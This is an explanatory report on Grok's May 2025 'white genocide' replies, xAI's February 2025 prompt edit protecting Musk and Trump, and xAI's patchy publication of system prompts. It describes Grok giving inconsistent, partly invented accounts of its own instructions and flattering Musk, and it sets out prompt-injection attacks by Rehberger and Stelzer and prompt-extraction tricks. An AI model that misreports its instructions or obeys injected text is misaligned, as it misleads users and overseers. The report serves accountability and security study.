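# Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025 and xAI's promises afterwards

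## What did Grok say on 14 May 2025, and how could one instruction cause it?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. By May 2025 xAI also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed the business, but this report uses the old name. People can use Grok privately in an app, or tag @grok in a conversation on X to get a public reply. Each time a chatbot answers, it receives the developer's written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. The Grok bot on X and the app have separate system prompts.

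On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering posts about baseball, pets and television with paragraphs about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and keep a monitoring team on duty around the clock.

### The claim about South Africa

"White genocide" is a far-right conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people. In the South African version, attackers are murdering white farmers because of their race. Some farm attacks are brutal, but the evidence on victims and motives is against the theory. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, cite police data suggesting that the attacks affect all racial groups and that most are motivated by theft. They also cite a 2018 analysis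 by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that tracks extremism, which found that white South Africans, roughly 9% of the population, are underrepresented among murder victims. A South African court rejected the genocide claim in February 2025, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025).

Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has repeatedly promoted the claim, and Grok had repeatedly contradicted it. On 24 March 2025 Musk complained on X that the "legacy media" never mention white genocide in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’* reports that when a user asked Grok to check, it replied that no trustworthy source supported Musk.

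The subject was then in the American news. On Monday 12 May the first white South Africans whom the Trump administration had accepted as refugees landed near Washington. They were Afrikaners, members of the minority that ruled the country under apartheid, and President Trump said they were escaping a genocide. The next day Musk shared a video of a road lined with white crosses and commented "So many crosses". The account that had posted it said each cross represented a murdered white farmer. Hours before someone changed the prompt, users again asked Grok. It answered that the crosses commemorate farmers of every race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

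### How a tagged post becomes a reply

Grok runs on a language model, a program that takes a text and computes which words are likely to come next. It adds one, then repeats the calculation on the longer text. Training fixes the numbers, called weights, that this calculation uses. Anything specific to the occasion, such as the user's question or today's news, has to be in the text the model receives.

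Users prompt the Grok bot by tagging @grok, usually under somebody else's post. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% of the requests were replies in an existing thread. Many were as short as "Is this true?", so the software has to give the model the post being asked about along with the request.

It does this with a prompt template, a prompt with blanks that software fills in for each use. xAI published the bot's template after the incident, and Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces it. The template first identifies the model as Grok, replying to a user on X. It then has one blank for the user's query and another for an analysis of the post, which is prepared in an earlier step and described as similar to a first-pass internet search. The standing instructions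 that follow limit the reply to 750 characters, require it to be in the language of the query, and tell the model to be "extremely skeptical" and not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The software joins all this into one text, the model continues it, and the continuation is posted on X as the reply. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of verification requests on X, found that replies took a median of 59 seconds.

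The template's wording may have been somewhat different on the morning of 14 May, but its design explains how a single line could affect so many replies. Only the blanks change between requests, so the model receives any sentence added to the fixed part with every request, whatever the question. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so it requires no retraining. It takes effect as soon as the service loads the new file, and deleting the line undoes it just as fast.

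Such a line also can't be reliably confined to one topic. An employee given a note about South Africa would use it only for questions about South Africa, but a model predicts each next word from everything in its input. If that input contains a photograph of a dog, the words "is this true?" and a statement about white genocide, all three influence the reply. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said of a later Grok failure that models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" because they are still predicting the next word (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

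### 14 and 15 May, hour by hour

xAI puts the change at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. Its statement says "PST", although California was on daylight time, and the press took it to mean the local clock, which makes it 6:15 a.m. in New York.

Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at the *New York Times*, was the first person known to have pointed out the problem. Hip-Hop Wired links to Toler's post, whose ID number encodes the time of posting, 10:29 a.m. Pacific, a little over seven hours after the change. By then, anyone who opened the Grok account's page of replies could see the fault. Toler wrote of being unable to stop reading the page. Gizmodo ran its own test that day and published the first news report.

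The Daily Beast reported that most of the replies had been deleted by Wednesday afternoon, and Gizmodo noted at 3:45 p.m. Pacific that X had removed the reply to its test "along with so many others". By Thursday morning, according to Quartz, nearly all of them were gone and the bot no longer mentioned South Africa unless a user brought it up. xAI, which had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, posted its explanation late on Thursday, roughly 40 hours after the change.

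xAI said when the fault started but not when it ended. If the start time is right, the bot had been faulty for seven hours when Toler posted, and the fault continued for some time afterwards. If it was also fixed by the time of the deletions that Gizmodo saw, it lasted at most twelve and a half hours. The "few hours" in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* probably refers to the period when people were watching. xAI is the only source for the start time. Axios mentioned users' screenshots of similar replies from "the past few days", which would contradict xAI's account, but could not verify them.

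Nobody outside the company can say how many people received such a reply. The sample in *Asking Grok* covers the right dates, but Bobek and colleagues left out exchanges they could not retrieve, such as those with deleted posts.

### What the replies looked like

On Wednesday, 14 May, Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, showed Grok a photograph from the Westminster dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok's answer began, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial", according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Gizmodo got a similar answer when it asked the same question under a comedy writer's picture of a puppy.

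Several of the questions were about baseball. One user wanted to check the salary of the pitcher Max Scherzer. Grok's reply, as quoted by Fast Company (2025), was about farm murders and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers. Another user asked for the statistics of the shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Grok gave a figure and then discussed "the South African context", although nobody had mentioned South Africa.

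Grok returned to South Africa even after users complained. Under a video of a piglet, a user had written only "analysis" and received a paragraph on South African land reform and murder rates. The user objected that the video was about a pig. Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Unhinged Grok AI Is Rambling About “White Genocide”*, quotes the response, in which Grok conceded that the video was "indeed about a pig, not white genocide" and then continued "On that topic" with more about farm attacks. In the Scherzer thread, too, Grok apologized and went straight back to South Africa. This is to be expected from the way the bot works, because an apology is just generated text and doesn't change the system prompt. When the user writes again, the software assembles a fresh input that still includes the extra line.

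The replies were less one-sided than the headlines suggested. In most of those on record, Grok called the genocide claim contested and mentioned that courts or police data point to ordinary crime. In the puppy reply, it professed skepticism "of both sides". When someone asked where a landscape photograph was taken, it went further, calling distrust of "mainstream denials" warranted and citing Musk as a voice on the matter. The published template plausibly explains this wavering, since it tells Grok both to be balanced and to be suspicious of mainstream sources. Grok would have had to weigh an added instruction to endorse the theory against both.

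Some questions did not trigger the fault. Gizmodo asked about a famous joke post on the price of candles and about a *Time* article, and got normal answers. The user who had asked about Musk's claim in March asked again on 14 May, and Grok still answered that no credible evidence supported it.

### What Grok reported about its instructions

xAI did not publish the altered text with its statement, and no later release of it is known. What circulates instead is wording that Grok produced when users asked. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci posted one version while the story was breaking, as Neowin's *Altman mocks Musk's Grok AI over its sudden 'white genocide' obsession* (2025) shows. In the wording that *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* quotes, the prompt told the model to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". It was also to make sure that its answers reflected this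 view "even if the query is unrelated".

This is weak evidence. A model asked about its prompt produces a likely continuation, and an invented instruction can sound as plausible as a real one. Grok's accounts also contradict each other. It told Fortune that its creators had "explicitly directed" it to accept the narrative. An answer printed in Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025) attributed the behavior to a fine-tuning update, that is, a round of extra training. A third answer, in The Present Age (2025), denied any directive and attributed the behavior to badly weighted training data. That answer linked to news articles about the incident, so it was based at least partly on press coverage. After xAI posted its explanation, Grok began to mention a "rogue employee", as VentureBeat reported.

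Some of these accounts are more credible than others, though. While the altered line was in place, it was part of the text the model was continuing, and models can copy from that text. After the correction there was nothing left to copy, so the later explanations are close to worthless. The most telling remarks were unprompted. When a user asked, in cruder words, whether we are all doomed, Grok referred to the white genocide "which I'm instructed to accept as real". Asked about a video on a budget bill, it answered that "the context mentions" white genocide and "Kill the Boer" but no specific legislation, though neither topic had come up in the user's question or the video. That reply and the Henderson reply, with its "South African context", both read as if the model had a stray passage in its input.

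Outside experts had reached the same diagnosis before xAI said anything. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that xAI was probably putting text about white genocide in front of whatever users sent. He argued that a subtler change to the weights would have taken much longer and would have affected only relevant questions. The claim about relevant questions is doubtful, because in 2024 Anthropic, a rival developer, amplified the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge inside its model Claude, which then brought up the bridge whatever people asked. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech raised that precedent and also suggested that fine-tuning might have gone wrong. Off-topic replies alone cannot rule out either explanation. Grok's references to a "context" and an instruction make a changed prompt more likely, and xAI then said that someone had changed the prompt.

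Without the prompt's text, it is unclear whether anyone intended Grok to raise the topic in answers to unrelated questions. Golbeck thought someone had wanted a set answer on South Africa and "made a mistake so it was coming up a lot more often". If the prompt included the words "even if the query is unrelated", Grok was following its instructions.

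## How did xAI explain the change, and how does it compare with February 2025?

xAI explained the fault in a single post on X of about 200 words. It went up on the evening of Thursday 15 May in California. Some outlets date it to 16 May because it was already Friday in other time zones. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carries a timestamp of 4:50 a.m. UTC on 16 May, which was 9:50 p.m. on Thursday in California.

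### The statement, claim by claim

VentureBeat reprinted xAI's post in full. xAI began with the time of the change, "approximately 3:15 AM PST". A time that exact probably came from a log of edits to the prompt, and such logs usually record which account made each edit. So xAI may well have known which account was responsible when it wrote the post.

xAI said in a post that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The post doesn't name the topic or mention South Africa or white genocide. The phrase suggests that someone wanted a set answer on one subject.

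xAI then admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Code review is the rule that a second person must approve a change before it goes live. A company can build this rule into its software, which then refuses any edit without an approval, or it can simply ask employees to follow it. If xAI only asked, anyone with access to the prompt could have made the change alone. If the software enforced the rule, the person needed special privileges to get around it, and presumably few people had those. xAI didn't explain which it was, although the answer would narrow the list of suspects.

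The company also reported "a thorough investigation", which must have taken less than two days. The only findings it published were the time of the edit and the fact that the edit had bypassed review. It said the change broke "internal policies and core values" but did not identify any.

### The three promises

The rest of the post was about the future. xAI made three commitments:

1. "Starting now, we are publishing our Grok system prompts openly on GitHub." GitHub is a website where programmers share files and track changes to them. The public would be able to review the prompts and "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok".
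2. xAI would introduce "additional checks and measures" to ensure that its employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
3. It was setting up "a 24/7 monitoring team to respond to incidents with Grok's answers" that automated systems had not caught, "so we can respond faster if all other measures fail".

The promise to publish is the broadest, covering all of Grok's system prompts and every change to them from that day on. The promise about review has no deadline and doesn't describe the checks. It also refers only to "xAI employees", so it's unclear whether it binds Musk, the owner. The monitoring team was meant to limit the damage from bad answers after Grok had posted them.

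Reilly and Gold report in *A ‘rogue employee’ was behind Grok’s unprompted ‘white genocide’ mentions* that Nicolas Miailhe, who runs the AI testing company PRISM Eval, had mixed views of the plan. He thought more transparency was generally better for a bot on a large public platform, but that attackers could also study a published prompt to design prompt injections, which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

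### What xAI left out

xAI did not identify the person who made the change, give a motive or publish the altered text. Nor did it mention any consequence for those involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. CNN asked whether the company had suspended or dismissed the person and whether it would reveal a name, and had received no reply when it published its story. No later report by xAI on the investigation is known.

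The phrase "a rogue employee", which many people remember as the official explanation, comes from Grok's reply to xAI's post, not from xAI's statement. CNN's story nevertheless attributes it to the company in its opening sentence. The Associated Press report in Newsday says that "an employee at xAI" made the change. xAI never stated this outright, but it is a reasonable inference from the promise about employees and review.

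xAI could have published the lines altered in May. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks, the company quoted three lines of its prompt that it held responsible (reproduced in Willison, 2025). xAI may have kept the May text private because an order to endorse a conspiracy theory would have been embarrassing in itself, whereas the July lines were about tone and were embarrassing mainly for their effects.

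xAI's response can also be compared with Google's in early 2024, after the Gemini image generator produced Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers. Musk attacked Google at the time for "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". DiResta (2025), in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, recalls that the Google executive in charge paused the feature, explained the fault and apologized. xAI's post contains no apology, and no executive signed it.

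### The February incident

xAI had faced a similar embarrassment three months earlier. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, then its most advanced model, which Musk advertised as "maximally truth-seeking". Users soon got it to criticize him. It named Musk and President Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation on X, and in some answers it picked them as people who deserved the death penalty. xAI dealt with the death penalty answers by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok it was not allowed to make that choice.

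Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, a user asked Grok who the "biggest disinformation spreader" on X was and told it to show its instructions. According to Al-Sibai's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*, these included the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat reports that a user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots. The line was among Grok's instructions for using search results, so Grok was supposed to disregard some of what it found before answering. The instruction didn't work very well. In an exchange that Reason (2025) quotes from Business Insider, Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title, even though its visible reasoning showed the instruction.

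Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed on 23 February that the line was real, which makes the February wording much better evidence than anything Grok recited in May. In a series of replies on X, he called the change "obviously not in line with our values" and blamed an unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the employee "saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help". eWeek also reports that Babuschkin admitted code reviewers had missed the change.

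Babuschkin also complained that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, which seems to conflict with the change having been reviewed, since a review is a request for confirmation. Both statements can be true if the line passed review as a small part of a larger change, and The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) does describe reviewers overlooking it before a larger update. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, objected to managers blaming an employee on social media.

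xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, according to Babuschkin, who added that "Elon was not involved at any point". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes this denial, for which Babuschkin is the only source. The removal is easier to confirm. When Al-Sibai tested Grok afterwards, the instruction was gone and Grok again described Musk as frequently identified as a major spreader of disinformation.

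Babuschkin presented the affair as a success for openness, because xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. But the prompt contained a line telling Grok never to reveal it. Babuschkin said the line only stopped Grok from reciting the prompt by accident. Willison noted that by July 2025 the post about leaving prompts unprotected was no longer on X.

Grok's answers changed again after the reversal. When The Decoder tested it in April, Grok no longer named Musk or Trump and called the question inconclusive, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. Further training could have this effect, as could other controls that don't appear in a prompt. When someone asked for transparency about those too, Babuschkin replied "Good point", according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

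### How the two incidents compare

| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | Give "a specific response on a political topic"; full text never published |
| Direction of the bias | Protected Musk and Trump from criticism | Apparently supported a claim that Musk promotes |
| Who found it | Users who got Grok to show its instructions | Users who noticed off-topic replies |
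| Who xAI blamed | An unnamed former OpenAI employee | Nobody in particular |
| How review failed | Reviewers reportedly missed the change | Someone bypassed review |
| Remedy | Removal of the line | Restoration of the earlier prompt, plus three promises |

xAI should have learned from the February incident that a single politically loaded sentence could get into Grok's prompt and that the company might hear about it from outsiders. Babuschkin instead concluded that "the system is working as it should", although users had caught the sentence only after it was already affecting Grok's answers. The press quoted no promise from him to change the review process.

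xAI could have adopted a simple, better process by requiring separate approval for every edit to the prompt and having its software reject unapproved edits. A reviewer looking at the February line on its own would almost certainly have seen the problem. In May, the software would have blocked the edit unless the person making it could also turn off the check. xAI may have privately tightened its rules between the two incidents, but if so, the tighter rules did not prevent the May edit.

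### Who made the change in May?

No news report, testimony or court filing appears to have identified the person who made the change by December 2026. The evidence is circumstantial, and some of it is worthless. For example, when a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether Musk was responsible, it replied that the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern", but Grok has no way of knowing who was responsible.

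xAI's account points to an employee acting alone, and February makes that believable. If one employee had tried to help by protecting Musk from Grok's answers, another could have done the same. There was even an obvious occasion, because Grok had contradicted Musk's post about the white crosses hours before the edit. Gizmodo suggests that staff may have seen this and wanted to tilt Grok in their boss's favor. VentureBeat also raises the possibility of a disgruntled employee making a statement. Sabotage would explain why the fault was so conspicuous, but so would carelessness, and nothing else points to sabotage.

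The case for an order from above rests on Musk's interest in the subject and his record of intervening. In 2023, according to reporting by the newsletter Platformer that Gizmodo recalls, Musk was furious that President Biden's Super Bowl post had received 29 million views against 9 million for Musk's own. Musk flew to San Francisco and demanded changes to Twitter's algorithm, and users' feeds filled with Musk's posts. The *New York Times* later compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions under successive system prompts. It found that xAI had moved the bot to the right, sometimes in direct response to Musk's complaints, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This record makes an order plausible, but it isn't evidence that Musk gave one on 14 May.

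The time of the edit doesn't help much in identifying who made it either. It was the middle of the night in California, but Musk was traveling in the Middle East with Trump, and it was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar. Musk's silence is also hard to interpret. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that he had not commented on the incident by publication, though he had kept posting about the treatment of white South Africans.

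xAI's word "unauthorized" seems to exclude an order, but it doesn't quite. Suppose Musk or a manager told an engineer to fix Grok's answer at once, and the engineer skipped review to do it. The change would still have broken the company's rules, and xAI's statement would be accurate as far as it went.

The edit was most likely a clumsy attempt to correct Grok's answer on South Africa, whoever made it. David Harris, who teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN (2025) that Musk or someone on his team may have wanted Grok to hold certain political views and got a result they hadn't intended. The timing and xAI's phrase "a specific response" both fit this explanation. The main evidence against an accident is the phrase "even if the query is unrelated", which Grok may have invented. Harris also suggested data poisoning, in which outsiders flood a system with posts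 and queries to change how it behaves, but that was not the cause if xAI told the truth about the prompt.

### Did the same change cause Grok's doubts about the Holocaust?

On 15 May, the day after the edit, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the established figure of about six million and attributed it to "mainstream" sources. It then wrote that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" and suggested that people could manipulate such numbers for political ends. The answer also condemned the genocide.

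The next day, Grok blamed "a May 14, 2025, programming error", according to *Grok says it’s ‘skeptical’ about Holocaust death toll, then blames ‘programming error’* (2025). Some coverage attributed this explanation to xAI. The Guardian's headline, *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism* (Kassam, 2025), does so, while the article's text correctly attributes it to the chatbot. xAI's post doesn't mention the Holocaust, and The Decoder wrote on 19 May that the company had not clarified whether the two were connected.

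Grok's explanations of the reply were inconsistent. In one answer quoted by Futurism (2025), it defended the reply as "nuanced, not skeptical". In another, it attributed the reply to the unauthorized change and incorrectly said that xAI had called the change a rogue employee's action.

The edit could still have caused the Holocaust reply. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts of South Africa might have affected Grok's answers about other history. But Grok had stopped bringing up South Africa unprompted by Thursday morning, so the edit may have been removed before the Holocaust reply. Grok's ordinary template also encourages suspicion of mainstream sources, and could have produced the reply without any unauthorized change.

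## Did xAI publish Grok's prompts as it promised?

xAI partly kept this promise for six months and then stopped. It opened a repository called grok-prompts on GitHub, a public folder that keeps a dated history of changes, and put the first files there by 16 May 2025, within a day of its statement. GitHub dates the last update to 18 November 2025. Even during those six months, some of the instructions Grok was following never appeared in the repository.

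### What appeared in May 2025

The first files covered four products, according to Volcengine: the Grok 3 chat assistant, a research mode called DeepSearch, the Grok bot on X, and a button on X that makes Grok explain a post. Some instructions were trivial, such as a rule to write "X" instead of "Twitter", but others were closer to politics. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025) quotes the prompt for the explain button, in which xAI asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". "Based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions. The Verge contrasted this with the prompt for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which emphasizes users' wellbeing more.

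The repository's history begins with this upload and includes no earlier versions of the prompts. It therefore contains neither the February line about Musk and Trump nor the altered text of 14 May, and nobody outside the company can compare the prompt before, during and after the incident. xAI probably had older versions, since the name of the main chat file includes "0330", which looks like a date in March.

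Still, The Verge found that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that had made their system prompts public.

### Six months of updates

xAI changed the files several times that summer. On the evening of Sunday 6 July it added lines telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025) gives the time as 7:01 p.m. in New York. Reporters could see a politically important change almost at once and quote it exactly. The article also cautioned that xAI might have made other changes that it had not published.

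The repository was most useful a week later. xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a contested subject. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, recorded one search that combined Musk's account name with "Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza". According to The Decoder, Grok used a wider range of sources when a question began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you".

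xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduced on 15 July, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew that xAI had built it, and looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt and linked to the commits, GitHub's term for recorded changes. A new line required Grok's "independent analysis" in place of "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another commit dealt with questions about Grok's surname. It has none, so it had searched the web and found a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". The new text told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to an instruction not to search in such cases, and Willison could see that too. In this case xAI did what it had promised, and it explained the reason for the change as well.

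After July the updates became less frequent. In autumn 2025, xAI's list of GitHub repositories showed that grok-prompts had last changed on 2 September. The next known update came on 17 November, according to The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (20 November), which mentions a ban on "snarky one-liners". xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a report on the safety tests of a new model, has the same date, so the update probably accompanied that model's release.

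### No updates since November 2025

On 23 September 2026, xAI's list of repositories on GitHub still gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompts repository, which matches The Verge's date if the two differ only because of time zones. xAI had updated other repositories there as recently as 10 September. SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects, had already rated the prompts repository "Inactive" on its *grok-prompts* page at the end of May.

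xAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 between July and September 2026. A repository that last changed in November 2025 can't contain prompts written for any of them. During August xAI was announcing Grok 4.6 on one cloud platform after another, but it added nothing to grok-prompts.

The lack of updates to the repository matters because xAI has almost certainly changed the prompts. Outsiders have extracted purported prompts from later models by getting the models to repeat them. The version in *Grok 4.2* describes Grok as the leader of a team of AI agents named Harper, Benjamin and Lucas, who exchange messages before Grok writes the answer. *Grok 4.3 Beta System Prompt*, from April 2026, has long instructions for making spreadsheets. xAI has confirmed neither text, but it would be surprising if the company had added teams of agents and new tools without changing the instructions for using them.

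xAI also invited the public to comment on every prompt change, and people did. The number of open issues, as GitHub calls discussion threads about a project, rose from 46 in autumn 2025 to 66 in September 2026. There were also 27 open proposals to edit the files. By then, people were commenting on prompts that were ten months old.

### Prompts that never reached the repository

After the Grok bot posted antisemitic remarks on 8 July 2025, Willison looked for the cause in the published prompt. He wrongly picked out the lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims, which were new in the July update. On 12 July xAI published its own analysis, which Willison reproduces. The company had removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered, in tests called "ablations", and it blamed different lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically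 correct".

Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line had never been in the repository. An expert had used the published prompt for the purpose xAI advertised, but had been studying the wrong text. The mistake was easy to make because the two versions sound alike.

Willison concluded that somebody at xAI was updating the repository by hand, and doing it badly. In *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the machine learning teacher Jeremy Howard compared the repository to the ranking algorithm that X had put on GitHub, which he described as a partial copy "frozen in time". xAI could plausibly have forgotten to publish the missing lines, because it quoted them a few days later. But it did so only after a scandal, and without one the public might never have learned of them.

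The evidence about Grok 4 Heavy, a version that then cost $300 a month, is much weaker and doesn't establish that xAI was hiding anything. Howard relayed an anonymous subscriber's report of asking for the system prompt. The model replied that it couldn't show the prompt, then agreed that it had instructions to keep it secret. Willison first treated this as a retreat from openness, then added two corrections. He noted that the website may have failed to display a prompt containing formatting tags, since another user got some text out by having Grok replace the tags' brackets with underscores. He also noted that this text may have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could have found by searching the web. Howard still thought the secrecy was intentional, because a monitoring program seemed to cut answers off partway.

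The persona prompts are a clearer omission. Grok offers characters that users can talk to, including a romantic anime girl called Ani, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing their instructions. The conspiracy theorist's prompt included "You have wild conspiracy theories about anything and everything" and an instruction to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. These were system prompts for Grok, so the promise covered them, but the public got them through a leak. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, listed the repository's contents, and the list did not include the persona prompts.

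xAI did publish one more set of prompts, in a different repository. In July 2026 users discovered that its coding tool, Grok Build, could upload the whole folder in which they ran it. One person had lost control of passwords, photographs and private documents this way. xAI disabled the uploads and released the tool's code, 844,530 lines of it, with the prompts included. According to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, everything arrived in a single commit, so there was again no earlier history. One of the prompts tells the model not to reveal it, although anyone can now read it on GitHub. The release shows that xAI still publishes prompts when it wants to restore trust. It does nothing for users of the Grok bot on X, whose prompts caused the trouble in May 2025.

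### What a published prompt leaves out

Even an up-to-date repository would show only part of what Grok receives. The files are templates with blanks to be filled in and passages that are included only under certain conditions, so two people can get different prompts from the same file. In the Grok 3 chat template, for example, the line about searching the web appears only if search is on, and a passage about remembering past conversations appears only if memory is on.

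The blanks matter more, because a model can't reliably separate instructions from the material it is supposed to examine. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described how an attacker could exploit this. At the time, Grok's prompt began with the user's name, account and location, so an instruction hidden in a post could be written to affect only certain readers. For example, it could make Grok replace "Ulm, Germany" with "Seattle, USA" for anyone in the United States.

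Fabian Stelzer tried a similar attack in February 2025, without access to xAI's systems. Stelzer published posts on X containing an invented keyword and, in decorative characters, a request to write a haiku. Grok 3 searched X when answering questions, so when someone used the keyword, it found the posts and replied with a haiku praising Glif, the product Stelzer had chosen.

The published file does not show the text that software inserts into the template's blanks, so the repository might not reveal another incident like the one in May. An employee could put a political instruction into that software instead of into the fixed text, for example by adding it to what fills the Grok bot's blank for an analysis of the post. The instruction could then be in the prompt for every reply, while the file on GitHub would look normal.

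xAI can also change Grok's answers through training, without touching the prompt, and this may explain the softened answers about Musk in April 2025. Grok's answers favored Musk again that November, when for a day or so the bot on X said he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and funnier than Jerry Seinfeld. The Verge checked the prompts, which xAI had updated three days before, and found nothing that clearly explained the flattery. The new text included an instruction not to base answers on Musk's beliefs. When The Verge asked the private chatbot, it said James had the better physique, so the cause was probably specific to the bot on X, perhaps an unpublished prompt, a blank in the published prompt or a differently trained model.

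In a related objection in July 2025, the programmer Ian Bicking argued that it was credulous to blame a prompt for Grok's antisemitism, since a small change of wording doesn't push other companies' models that far. If Bicking is right, the same sentence in a prompt could be harmless in one model and dangerous in another, and people couldn't tell which by reading the published prompt.

Published prompts are still useful because they can give critics specific wording to object to. In January 2026, during a scandal over Grok's sexualized images, the Ars Technica article *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* (2026) used the repository to examine Grok's safety rules. The rules banned sexual material involving children, but also instructed Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. However, the rules were two months old by then, and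 only xAI knew whether Grok was still using them.

### How outsiders could check a live prompt

Willison proposed that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. This would take little effort and would keep xAI from forgetting to publish changes. It wouldn't stop a company that wanted to mislead people, because the company would control the software that copies the prompts.

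Without xAI's help, outsiders can also compare the published file with the prompt Grok recites to users. One screenshot is poor evidence, as the conflicting accounts of May 2025 showed, but several that match are much better. Willison argued on Hacker News that extracted prompts are usually accurate, because people using different tricks recover the same text and models are very good at repeating what they have just read. Another user suggested that a prompt could contain a decoy for Grok to recite, but Willison thought somebody would eventually uncover it. A mismatch between the recited prompt and the file would at least be a reason to ask xAI about it.

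A stronger check would be to attach a hash of the prompt template to each of the bot's public replies. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if even one letter of the text changes. Readers could compare the hash on a reply with the hash of the file on GitHub. xAI would also have to publish the text that filled the template's blanks. Even then, readers would have to trust xAI's servers to report the right hash. To remove the need for that trust, xAI could give an independent auditor access to the servers, or use processors that sign a statement of exactly which software they are running.

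### How xAI compares with Anthropic and OpenAI

None of the three companies offers proof of this kind, but they differ greatly in how much they publish.

| | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for chat products | Published from May to November 2025 | Published since August 2024, with a log of changes | Not published |
| Known omissions | Lines in use in July 2025, personas, later models | Descriptions of the tools Claude can use | All chat prompts |
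| Prompts for the coding tool | Published in July 2026 | Closed source as of December 2025 | Published |
| Detailed document on intended behavior | None | Yes | Yes |

xAI's repository was in one respect more generous than Anthropic's archive. It included text that xAI inserts when other companies' software uses Grok, whereas Anthropic's covers only the Claude website and mobile apps. But Anthropic has kept going. By mid-2026 its archive covered 13 models, several of them in more than one version. In April 2026 Willison used it to compare two successive Claude prompts, and called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat systems. A year earlier The Verge had put xAI in the same small group.

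The Future of Life Institute gives a more favorable account of xAI. It publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety, with sheets of evidence for the expert graders. Its November sheet, *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), states that xAI "regularly releases the full text" of the prompts used across its Grok products. "Regularly" was fair at the time, since xAI had made updates in July, September and November, but "full text" was not, given the lines missing in July and the personas.

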